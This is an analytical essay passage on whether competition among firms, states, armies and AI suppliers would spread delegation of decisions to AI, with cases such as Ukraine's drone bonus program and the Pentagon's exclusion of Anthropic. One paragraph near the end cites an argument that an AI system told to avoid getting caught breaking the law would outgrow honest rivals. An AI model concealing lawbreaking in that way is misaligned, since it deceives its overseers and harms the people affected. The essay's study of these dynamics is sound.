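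Recent research in other countries also suggests that an advantage takes a long time to make a firm larger. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records and found that more productive firms expanded their fixed assets faster only up to a point, beyond which the most productive expanded more slowly. In Sweden, differences in firm size grew between 1997 and 2017, but Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, finds that they grew only among older firms. A model in which some firms have a permanent and widening productivity lead reproduces this pattern, because the lead accumulates as firms age.

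### Why badly run firms survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that markets don't weed out poor performers quickly. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Dosi and colleagues found even wider gaps in output per worker. In the United Kingdom, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below.

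A wide productivity gap could also exist in a market with strong selection if new differences between firms appeared as fast as competition removed old ones, but Foster and colleagues note that the same plants tend to stay near the top or the bottom for years. Amundsen and Poschke point out that the leading firms are far ahead of the rest in productivity and also do much of an economy's business. Over the long run, markets do seem to favor better firms without getting rid of the worse ones.

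For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score management at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Poor management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. A family company that is cautious about delegating to AI might therefore survive for a long time in a market with little competition.

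Bloom and other economists then ran an experiment in India, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with other plants. The consultants introduced ordinary practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that got the advice had opened more plants. The owners had mostly been unaware of the practices or had doubted that the practices would be profitable.

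Competition hadn't driven out the badly run firms because the well-run ones couldn't expand easily. Owners tended to trust only relatives to fill senior jobs, so the number of suitable relatives limited how many plants a family could run.

The Indian result is one of the best reasons to doubt that past rates of selection will hold for AI. If a firm's growth depends on how many managers its owner can trust, software that can manage a plant removes that limit, and the firms that gain are those willing to delegate to it. A mill owner with two sons could open a tenth plant if he trusted the software more than he trusts a stranger, though he might not.

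American markets have meanwhile become less responsive to productivity. Decker and colleagues (2018) asked why fewer workers have been moving between businesses since 2000. Either differences in productivity between firms had narrowed, leaving less reason to move, or firms were responding less to changes in their own productivity. The differences had widened, which points to the second explanation. Among young high-technology firms, growth responded to productivity only half to two thirds as strongly as at its peak in the 1990s. The 2018 paper attributes this to rising adjustment costs and estimates that by 2010 the weaker response was reducing productivity growth in high-technology manufacturing by as much as two percentage points a year. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020), the published version, keeps the main finding but calls the evidence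 for a drag on overall productivity "suggestive". AI delegation would probably spread first among young technology firms, so a weaker response there matters more than one in, say, furniture making.

### Do firms behave as if they maximized profit?

Economists have argued for decades about how far selection can replace good decisions. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximized profit, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the geometry, though he has never studied it. Firms that happen to maximize profit prosper and gain the resources to expand, while the others lose resources and can survive only with outside help. Alchian made a more modest claim, that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. If Friedman was right, firms will end up delegating to AI wherever that is most profitable,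 and a warning against it can only change which firms do it.

Sidney Winter replied in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) that selection produces this result only under demanding conditions. Somebody has to try the profitable practice. New firms must not bring back unprofitable practices as fast as competition removes them, which is a real possibility because about half of new firms die within five years and others replace them. Successful firms also have to use their profits to expand, which many of the efficient manufacturers in Italy and France apparently didn't.

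Winter also stressed that a firm's success spreads a practice only if the firm keeps using it. If a firm does well one year with a pricing rule and drops it the next, its growth does not spread the rule. Changing conditions cause a related problem, because competition tests only what firms have had to do. A bank that lets AI approve loans might outgrow its rivals during ten years of cheap credit without anybody learning how the system lends in a crisis.

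Winter and Richard Nelson built a theory from these objections in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines for tasks such as setting prices, hiring and ordering stock. A firm keeps its routines while profits are acceptable and searches for better ones when they aren't. Routines play the role of genes, though Harré notes that, unlike genes, they operate inside governance structures that people have designed. The theory predicts that an insurer will start handing claims to AI after a bad year rather than when the AI becomes good enough. A cautious company would be least tempted to do so while its profits were acceptable.

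Software may meet some of Winter's conditions better than human habits do. When a restaurant chain opens a new branch, it has to teach the staff its routines, and they will learn them imperfectly. If an AI system sets prices and staffing, the chain can run an identical copy in the new branch, so a successful routine spreads unchanged as the firm grows. But the chain may not control the system. If an AI supplier replaces its model, the routines of thousands of firms could change at once, and what the firms had learned about the old model would be out of date.

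The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) that investments, internal politics and habit keep organizations from changing much, so a population of organizations changes mainly when new ones replace old ones. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they added that selection favors organizations that resist change. Customers and investors prefer organizations that are reliable and can account for what they do, and these qualities come from doing things the same way every time. Trying to change an organization's core can even kill it, because the organization loses the reliability it had built up.

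If Hannan and Freeman are right, warnings might make little difference to established organizations, most of which would not have reorganized around AI anyway. New organizations would introduce delegation, as the national chains introduced modern retailing. Their argument also suggests that organizations that delegate are unlikely to turn back. A company that has never had people approve its loans would have to build a credit department from nothing, and might not survive the attempt.

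The American manufacturing figures fit neither extreme. The within-plant part was between half and two thirds, but it would have been close to zero if plants never changed. The gaps between firms would also be far narrower than they are if selection worked as thoroughly as Friedman's argument requires. Which theory best describes an industry seems to depend on whether existing firms can adopt the new method, as steelmakers could but corner shops could not.

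### How large a gap would be enough

Delegating firms that start with 1% of an industry would need a growth gap of about 0.23 to hold half of it within twenty years, and firms that start with 10% would need about 0.11. To reach half within ten years, they would need gaps twice as large. The retail chains had a productivity lead of 35% and a growth gap of 0.023. The last column below shows the lead firms would need if the growth gap always rose in proportion to the logarithm of the lead, at the rate seen in retail.

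| Starting share | Time to reach half | Growth gap needed | Productivity compared with cautious firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 years | 0.11 | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.22 | 17 times |
| 1% | 20 years | 0.23 | 20 times |
| 1% | 10 years | 0.46 | 390 times |

The larger multiples are far outside the retail data, so they show only how much weaker ordinary market selection is than the task requires. A fourfold lead is conceivable, since some firms in the same British industry already differ by more than three times in output per worker, yet the leaders haven't taken over. An automated firm might have very high output per worker and still have to pay for computing, so its lead in total costs would be smaller.

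Retail is probably a poor guide for some markets. A chain has to find sites, build stores and train staff, while a company that sells automated bookkeeping can serve a new customer almost at once. In young markets like that, investors willing to pay for rapid growth could plausibly produce gaps of 0.2 or more, at least until most customers have chosen a supplier. The displacement that Imas, Koh and Legg describe, in which human firms become unprofitable all at once, would also happen faster than any estimate based on past averages would predict.

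In established industries, delegating firms would more likely grow a percentage point or two faster than their rivals each year. With a gap of 0.02, firms that together held 1% of an industry would hold about 1.5% twenty years later. If most of the industry had handed its decisions to AI by then, it would be mainly because existing companies had changed their policies, on their own or under new owners or chief executives.

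## How war selects states, armies and suppliers

War may remove cautious organizations much faster than market competition does. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, while American retail chains took thirty years to raise their share of sales from half to two thirds. Defeat is only one way war can spread a practice such as delegation to AI. A conqueror can take over a state that fought badly, and governments that watched can copy the winner. An army can also give more equipment to its successful units, and a defense ministry can choose which companies to buy from.

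| Process | What happens to a cautious organization | Whose caution it gets around | Who could stop it by heeding a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | An enemy absorbs it or replaces its government | The defeated leaders' | The attacking state's leaders |
| Imitation | It copies the winner and stops being cautious | Nobody's | Its own leaders |
| Reallocation among units | Other units get more of the equipment | The unit commander's | Whoever decides how to share out equipment |
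| Choice of suppliers | It loses contracts to companies that accept the ministry's terms | The supplier's | The ministry |

A warning against AI delegation that persuaded only colonels and company directors would achieve less than one might expect, because a ministry can move equipment and contracts to people who reject the warning. Persuading every defense minister would achieve much more, but a minister who opposed delegation could still accidentally spread it by rewarding units for their results without asking how they got them.

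### Competition between states

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard account of how competition shapes states. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to provide for its own safety, and those that do it badly suffer. Waltz compared this to a market and expected competing states, like competing firms, to become alike, especially in their weapons and armies.

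Waltz also remarked that states die much less often than firms, which weakens the comparison between them. If badly run states mostly survive, states become alike mainly because their leaders see what happened to others and copy the successful ones. Leaders' beliefs then matter a great deal, because a leader can refuse to copy.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful version, "military–economic adaptationism", in defence of a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. In his account, people choose how to use technology, but military and economic competition limits which choices last. How well this describes events depends mostly on the scale. People in a single ministry visibly decide what to do with a new weapon over a few years, but any one decision probably matters much less across all the major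 powers over a century.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that a defense minister who insists on human approval for every missile launch is making a real choice that may hold for decades. Most air defenses could still end up firing without human approval if countries that made the opposite choice became stronger. Like the claim that the cautious will "eventually" be displaced, the theory doesn't specify how long this would take. Dafoe also treats the theory as a special case of a more general theory of selection, so something other than military or economic strength could decide which practices last.

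### How often states disappear

Conquest is the clearest case of selection that works whatever leaders believe, but it has become rare. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal found that roughly a quarter of the states that existed between 1816 and 2000 lost their independence violently, nearly all of them before 1945. Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States has supported since the Second World War.

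She also found that states lying between two rival powers were especially likely to die. This is a problem for any argument that conquest improves armies, since a state with a well-run army can disappear because of its location, and an island state with a badly run army can survive for centuries.

State deaths this rare produce little selection under the growth-gap formula. If cautious states have a 0.2% chance of conquest each year and delegating states have 0.1%, the growth gap is 0.001, and delegating states would need about 2,200 years to go from a tenth of all states to half. This estimate understates the effect of a war between great powers, since one defeat can shift a large part of the world's military strength at once. It also leaves out the territory and money that a state can lose without disappearing.

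Conquerors can also replace a government and let the state survive. Fazal argues that this has become a substitute for annexation since 1945. The United States and its allies did it in Iraq in 2003. Replacing governments could remove leaders who refused to delegate to AI, much as a takeover removes a cautious chief executive. But a victor picks the new government mainly for its loyalty, so there is no strong reason to expect the new government's army to delegate more than the old government's did.

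### Copying the winner

Military methods can spread widely without any state disappearing. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos studied how South American countries rebuilt their armies after Prussia defeated France in 1871. Chile brought in German officers in the 1880s, though it had just won a war against Peru and Bolivia. Argentina, which feared Chile, later adopted the German model. Brazil turned to French advisers after France and its allies won the First World War. Resende-Santos argues that states copy whichever army has proved itself in a great-power war, and that they copy sooner and more thoroughly when they feel threatened.

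Governments seem to copy weapons more readily than other technology. The Journal of Politics blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have generally adopted new arms much faster than other new technology. Rulers often had modern weapons while the rest of the country was still at an early stage of development.

Much older evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies 373 societies used over nearly 10,000 years. World population, closeness to the main trade routes, and the arrival of iron and horse-riding predicted how advanced a region's weapons were. A state's size and the sophistication of its government made little difference. The researchers describe how, once a weapon had given one society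 an advantage, its neighbors faced an existential pressure to adopt it. But they recorded the technologies each society used regardless of how it acquired them. If horse archers appear in a valley, the farmers there may have learned to ride, or riders may have conquered them.

*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad 2021) examines whether countries adopt technology faster when rival states are more evenly matched and leaders therefore have more to fear. It covers twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries.

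They measured how unevenly the world's population, industry and military resources were spread among states, using an index that is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. If one state had 70% of the resources and three others had 10% each, the index would be 0.6. In the period they studied, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Use of a new technology per person grew 4.26% a year on average. When resources were spread more evenly, with the index one standard deviation below its mean, the expected rate was 5.6%, so use would double in about 12 years instead of 16.

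Milner and Solstad explain this with a model in which a government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from blocking it (x = 0) to backing it fully (x = 1). It picks the x that maximizes

$$3V(x;\tau) + g_f(x) + g_c(x)$$

V is the value of being able to withstand a challenge from abroad, and it rises with x, the government's support for the technology. The terms g_f and g_c are the technology's effects on established firms, which lose by it, and on consumers, who gain. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all want the country to survive, and the firms and consumers reward the government for policies they like. The intensity of international competition, τ, rises if disputes become more likely or if states become more equal in strength. As τ rises, an extra unit of support adds more to V, so the government supports the technology more, even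 though the firms still dislike it.

A warning about AI could enter this model as another loss that grows with x. If the loss is moderate and τ is high, a government that fully believes the warning will still delegate, which is the incentive route. The model doesn't include a leader who refuses to delegate whatever her rivals do, so the results are little evidence of what would happen to her country.

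The effect is large, but other factors also matter. In the yearly data for the whole world, the spread of power accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in the pace of adoption. In the data for single countries and technologies, all the factors in the main analysis together explain only about 9%. Milner and Solstad also found that civil war slowed adoption and democracy sped it up, and other researchers have shown that established industries can hold a technology back for a long time by lobbying.

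China and Japan both faced threatening Western powers in the nineteenth century, but only Japan quickly rebuilt its state and army. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) looks for the reason in whether a country's elite believed in the methods it would have to adopt. China suffered heavily for falling behind, losing a war to Japan in 1895, but it survived as a state. Competition weakened its cautious government over decades, and its own subjects overthrew the ruling dynasty in 1912.

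### Why armies learn slowly

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that armies learn much from war. He argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that selection would improve armies only if wars were frequent, the better army usually won and losers disappeared. But a state may go decades without a serious war. When it does fight, the outcome also depends on allies, geography, money and luck, so generals disagree about why the winner won. Sharman adds that armies often copy foreign methods to look modern, whether or not the methods work.

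Sharman argues that in the centuries before 1800, the Europeans who traded and settled around the coasts of Asia and Africa had mostly tiny forces, relied on local allies and deferred to much stronger empires, such as the Mughals in India. Some of those empires grew for generations without adopting European methods. This challenges the usual account, in which superior guns and drill gave Europeans the upper hand. If Sharman is right, large differences between armies can last a very long time, and an army that is cautious about delegating to AI might survive among armies that delegate.

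Armies find it especially hard to learn about technologies with many uses. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed armies through many separate uses, from searchlights to radio. Inventors and magazines of the time instead predicted electric rays that would kill whole armies, but no such weapon ever appeared.

Electricity took decades to change how navies fought. Britain's navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but only about half its battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Captains who had made their own decisions when nobody could reach them would have to take orders by radio. It took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to complete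 the change.

That episode looks like the opposite of a warning about AI, since the officers were resisting a loss of their own power. It shows how long people inside an army can hold out against a useful technology. The reluctant officers lost because their own political superiors overruled them, not because an enemy removed them.

Ding and Dafoe argue that an army's gains from such a technology depend on civilian industry. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to keep up with Britain. Electrified factories then mattered as much as electrical weapons. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. A state whose army is cautious about AI could therefore still gain a military advantage if its companies delegate to it successfully, and an army that delegates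 might gain little if its country's industry is weak. Market competition can affect military competition because a gap in economic growth that builds up slowly can end up deciding a war.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, though, because a navy had to rebuild its ships to use electric power, while a drone can get new guidance software overnight. Armies can also learn faster than Sharman's argument implies if they record enough fighting. There are a few dozen wars from which to judge whether mass conscription wins wars, but there may be thousands of videos showing whether a certain drone hits trucks.

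### Japan's guns

Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a superior weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the warlords fighting over the country. The Tokugawa family won the last of these wars in 1615 and ruled for about 250 years. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the new rulers put gunmakers under government control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, while the warrior class went back to the sword. Perrin hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to give up nuclear weapons.

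Perrin's story depends on Japan's rulers having no serious enemies. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home, and no foreign power seriously threatened to invade. In the terms used for markets, selection had already left one winner, so no rival remained to punish a ruler who let his gunners decline. Milner and Solstad's model implies the same, because a government that expects no challenge can follow its own tastes or the wishes of its warriors.

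Historians have since cast doubt on how much Japan gave up. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept many guns, largely to protect their crops from wild animals. Lords kept guns in their armories too. More accurately, Japan regulated guns and stopped improving them, partly because nobody was fighting. Others dispute how important guns had been in the first place. The historian Stephen Morillo compares Japan and Europe in *Guns and Government* (2017). He sides with those who doubt that gunpowder was the main cause of political change, and thinks that strong governments made effective infantry possible rather than the reverse.

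The case is therefore weak evidence that rulers can renounce a weapon because they think it wrong, and better evidence that a practice can stagnate for two centuries once competition stops. Later events support selection more directly. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords began buying modern rifles. In 1868, an alliance led by two of the best-armed domains overthrew the Tokugawa. Japan survived as a state, but the Tokugawa, who had let their weapons fall behind, lost power even though they too had begun to modernize by then.

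The spread of AI delegation would pause in a similar way only if rivals disappeared or stopped fearing one another. Conquest could bring that about, and so might an agreement, such as the rules on autonomous weapons that governments have begun to discuss at the UN.

### Points for verified strikes

Units within one army don't compete as companies do. Ding and Dafoe point out that the units nominally share a mission and get their money mainly from one source. Ukraine has nonetheless built something much like a market. Its Army of Drones Bonus program gives a unit points when it strikes a target and uploads video evidence, which specialists check. The unit spends its points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment in an online store, Brave1 Market.

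The program has grown quickly, from 95 drone units competing for points in August 2025 to 400 a few months later (DroneXL, 2025). By November 2026, units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment, according to *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store* (Mukhina, 2026). Over the same year, Ukraine's recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). The increase is poor evidence that the points improved units' performance, because Ukraine also had many more drones to fly, and a hit doesn't always destroy its target.

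Such a program can spread a practice even if nobody changes their methods. Suppose two units each get 100 drones a month from central supply, and each verified hit earns a unit one more drone the following month. One unit hits its target with 15% of its drones and the other with 75%. The first soon settles at about 118 drones a month, and the second reaches nearly 400 within a year. The better unit then flies more than three quarters of the drones, though no commander has changed his methods and neither unit has lost anybody. If each hit earned two drones, the better unit's fleet would keep growing by more than half every month until it ran out of pilots or targets.

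The two hit rates are realistic. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, put the success rate at 10% to 20% for drones that people steer all the way and 70% to 80% for drones that guide themselves at the end of the flight. The rates differ mainly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone arrives. These are estimates from people involved in the war, not results of a controlled trial, and better units may have got the new drones first.

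Most of this gain doesn't come from delegation as defined here. The pilot usually chooses the target, and software steers the last part of the flight. A cautious army could use such drones and still have a person approve every strike. CSIS judged in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield, mainly because the AI wasn't good enough. AI has improved a great deal since then. If drones scored more hits when they also picked their own targets, the points program would favor units that let them do so, and a commander who heeded a warning against it would get a smaller share of the equipment.

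The ministry can prevent this, because it sets the point values. It doubled the points for hitting soldiers in September 2025, when Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) lists several later changes. In March 2026 the ministry added extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems, in April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as much as an infantryman, and in December it offered five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered drones. It can also reward restraint. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*.

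Ukraine's leaders have so far used this power to encourage automation. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, who now runs the defense ministry, told The Guardian (*Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*) that Ukraine was offering incentives for drones in which AI recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight. Supply units earned points for sending autonomous vehicles to the front instead of people. These incentives reward automation whether or not it gives better results, so they reflect what the leaders believe.

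The program therefore combines selection among commanders with choice by the leaders above them. It can shift resources away from a commander who refuses to use AI without anyone having to persuade or dismiss him. The minister still decides what earns points, though units may earn them in ways he did not expect. Commanders can also copy one another, which is part of the program's purpose. Averre describes soldiers seeing which weapons work and buying more of them, while manufacturers adapt their designs in response.

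Other governments are copying Ukraine too. Denmark and Britain have arranged to train their own systems on Ukraine's collection of about five million labeled battlefield images. Fedorov said that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia might be building its own points system. In both cases, leaders have to decide to copy.

### The supplier that refused

A defense ministry can get around the beliefs of people who run AI companies by choosing which companies supply it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic over military use of its Claude models. The department wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

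The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. This label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic challenged it in court, and in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate challenge, found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its options after that ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

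The refusal had a limited effect on the spread of military AI. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, so one company's caution changed whose models it used more than whether it used any. Directors who heed a warning can keep their company's products out of a weapon, but they can keep AI out of it only if every other capable company also refuses, or if their product is so much better that the armed forces would accept their conditions.

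The ministry's leaders chose to exclude Anthropic for reasons that had little to do with which model performed best. Unlike most customers, they knew about the company's methods and objected to them. A defense secretary who shared Anthropic's worries could have preferred it for the same limits that led these leaders to exclude it, and a later secretary could reverse the decision.

The loss is also weak evidence about whether cautious AI companies will shrink. Losing the contracts is a one-time cost unless military sales grow faster than the rest of the company's business or the label drives away other customers. In October, several months into the dispute, METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up, so the exclusion had evidently not crippled it.

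Anthropic's exclusion may affect other suppliers more than the lost contracts affect Anthropic. A director who sees a rival excluded for setting limits may decide not to set any, even if she thinks they are right. The Pentagon's terms would then spread through the industry by the incentive route again, without any company going out of business.

### A command created by decision

Governments can also create delegating organizations directly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) describes plans for a new American command that would bring the military's drone efforts together. Under the memo, dated November 30, the command is meant to start work by October 1, 2027.

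Nothing has selected this command, because it doesn't exist yet. Leaders decided to create it, perhaps because they had watched the war in Ukraine, and they could still change their minds. Its name doesn't prove that it will delegate much to AI, since the name would also fit drones that a human pilots at every moment.

Once the command exists, though, selection could start to matter. It would have its own budget, and most of its officers would believe in autonomous weapons, since skeptics would be less likely to apply. If its units did well in exercises or in a war, Congress might give it more money at the expense of the army, navy and air force. The American military as a whole could then delegate more to AI even if the generals in those services stayed as cautious as before. A founder who ignores a warning can affect an industry in the same way, but he has to find customers first, while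 a new command gets its money from the leaders who created it.

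## What selection misses: rare disasters and shared harms

Customers, boards and defense ministries mostly reward recent results. But if the warnings about AI delegation are true, much of the damage may come years after the gains or fall on people who had no part in the decision. Whether organizations that delegate would then lose ground to competitors depends on who suffers the damage and when.

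If hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval, things could go wrong in three ways. In independent ruin, one hospital sets its system up badly, harms its patients and closes, while the others carry on. In a common failure, most of the hospitals use the same model, and a flaw in it hurts all of them in the same week. In a shared harm, the systems prescribe antibiotics so freely that resistant bacteria spread, even to patients whose doctors still choose the drugs.

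### A ten-point lead

Suppose delegating firms start with 10% of the economy and grow 15% a year as long as nothing goes wrong, while cautious firms grow 5% a year.

If each delegating firm also has a yearly chance q of independent ruin, delegating firms as a group grow by a factor of 1.15 × (1 − q) a year. They gain share as long as this is more than 1.05, so selection favors caution only when q is above 8.7%. At 5% a year, about 64% of the original delegating firms would be gone within twenty years, but the survivors would have grown so much that the delegating share would still have doubled, to about 20%. A practice can therefore spread while it ruins most of the firms that adopt it. These failures would be easy to count, and lenders who saw one delegating firm in twenty go under every year would probably charge the rest more.

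A failure that hits all delegating firms at once gives no warning. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a failure that destroys them all. There is a 67% chance that nothing happens in the first twenty years, and in that case delegating firms would have a perfect record and hold about 41% of the economy. A chief executive who stayed six years would have an 89% chance of leaving before the failure. After fifty years, which is the average wait, delegating firms would hold 91% of the economy if the failure still hadn't happened. If it came then, selection would favor the cautious firms only after the failure had destroyed most of the economy.

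A milder shared failure hardly slows the spread. If every delegating firm lost half its business in year twenty, their combined share would drop from 41% to about 26%, then return to 41% in less than eight years.

Firms that buy from the same supplier can fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes affected airlines, banks and hospitals that had each made a reasonable choice of software. Few companies make leading AI models, so firms that delegate to AI may depend just as heavily on a shared supplier. The failure ruined almost none of CrowdStrike's customers, however, so firms with other suppliers gained little from choosing differently.

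Suppose delegation causes a shared harm that reduces every firm's business each year by the same percentage, equal to a fifth of delegating firms' share of the economy. Everyone loses 2% when delegating firms hold a tenth of the economy and 20% when they hold all of it. Because both groups lose the same percentage, the harm doesn't change the delegating share, which still reaches 41% after twenty years. By then the economy has almost stopped growing, with delegating firms growing about 5.6% a year and cautious ones shrinking 3.5%. An economy of only cautious firms would grow 5% a year, while one of only delegating firms would shrink 8%.

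Selection gives cautious firms no advantage when a harm is shared, however large the harm, because they lose the same percentage as the other firms.

It is disputed whether the harms from AI are likely to be shared. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas everybody bears the risk of climate change together. If so, selection would act against recklessness with AI more strongly than it does against pollution. But these harms may still reach everybody else soon afterwards.

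Harm to customers is a more hopeful case, because customers can leave. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with AI companies and can pay to check whether a product is safe. Suppose a company earns 4 from a customer in each round and safety costs it 1. Over ten rounds, a customer who checks and leaves after one unsafe round is worth an average of 0.4 a round to an unsafe company and 3 to a safe one. A customer who never checks is worth 4 to the unsafe company and 3 to the safe one. Users who have found a product reliable have less reason to keep paying for checks, which can allow unsafe products to spread. Bashir and colleagues find that safe products become widespread when users can still afford to check occasionally and penalties for unsafe products exceed the cost of safety.

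Customers also can't punish misconduct they don't notice. Hendrycks compares an AI system told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so he expects it to do better in general. A company that used it would outgrow an honest rival unless somebody discovered the lawbreaking.

### When markets reward accurate beliefs

Economists have similarly asked whether traders in financial markets who judge a danger correctly end up with the money when other traders ignore it.

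*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives an example with two possible events each year, which we can take to be a disaster and a quiet year. Traders can buy one security that pays only after a disaster and another that pays only after a quiet year. They all save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two securities in proportion to how likely they think each event is. The price of each security is then the average probability that traders assign to its event, weighted by their wealth.

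Suppose the true chance of disaster is 2% a year. A warned trader knows this, while a careless one thinks the chance is 0.1%. In every quiet year, the warned trader's wealth falls by 1.9% relative to the careless trader's, so after twenty quiet years she has lost almost a third of her relative wealth. But when a disaster comes, her relative wealth rises twentyfold. On average, the logarithm of her relative wealth rises by 0.041 a year. Blume and Easley point out that relative wealth changes by exactly the rule a statistician would use to update the odds between two theories.

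For markets of this kind, they derive a survival index for each trader:

$$\text{survival index} = \ln \beta - \sum_{e} \rho_e \ln\frac{\rho_e}{\hat\rho_e}$$

Here β measures patience, or how much the trader values consumption next year compared with this year. The true chance of event e is ρ, and the trader's estimate of it is ρ̂. The sum is zero if the estimates are right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. Patience can make up for error, so a careless trader with a β of 0.995 would outlast the warned trader if the warned trader's β were 0.95.

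In 1992, Blume and Easley showed that if everybody saves at the same rate, a trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth ends up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that, among equally patient traders, the accurate ones drive out the rest.

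Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can buy and sell claims on every possible event. The result can fail in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe one way this can happen. Optimists bid up the price of an asset, and accurate traders, seeing that it is overpriced, sensibly spend more now and save less, so their share of wealth shrinks.

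De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, showed that traders who misjudge risk can even come to hold most of a market's wealth. Suppose shares beat bonds by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A fairly risk-averse investor who knows this might put half her money into shares. Another investor with the same tastes thinks the variance is half its true size, so he puts in everything. In the long run, his wealth outgrows bonds by about 4% a year, while hers outgrows them by about 2.5%. He gets richer than she does by taking more risk than he would accept if he understood it. He would fall behind her only if he borrowed enough to hold more than two and a half times his wealth in shares.

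Blume and Easley object that prices are fixed in De Long and colleagues' model, so the two kinds of traders aren't really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might profit from those mistakes.

### Why a cautious company can't collect on its bet

The results about compounding apply to organizations as well as traders. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of each year's result, so a rare loss has to be very large to outweigh a steady lead. In the example with a 2% yearly chance of a common failure, each failure would have to destroy about 99% of delegating firms' business to cancel their ten-point lead.

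A cautious company would gain less from being right than the warned trader does. The trader gains because the careless trader sold her a claim on the disaster and has to pay when it happens. A cautious company has no such claim on its delegating rivals. If those rivals all failed when they held 41% of the economy, the cautious firms' share would rise from 59% to 100%. That is a 1.7-fold gain, in a smaller economy, compared with the twentyfold rise in the warned trader's relative wealth.

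Caution also costs a company more than it cost the trader. The trader gave up 1.9% in a quiet year, an amount that depends on how likely the disaster is. A cautious company gives up whatever delegation would have earned, ten points of growth a year in the example, regardless of how large the danger is.

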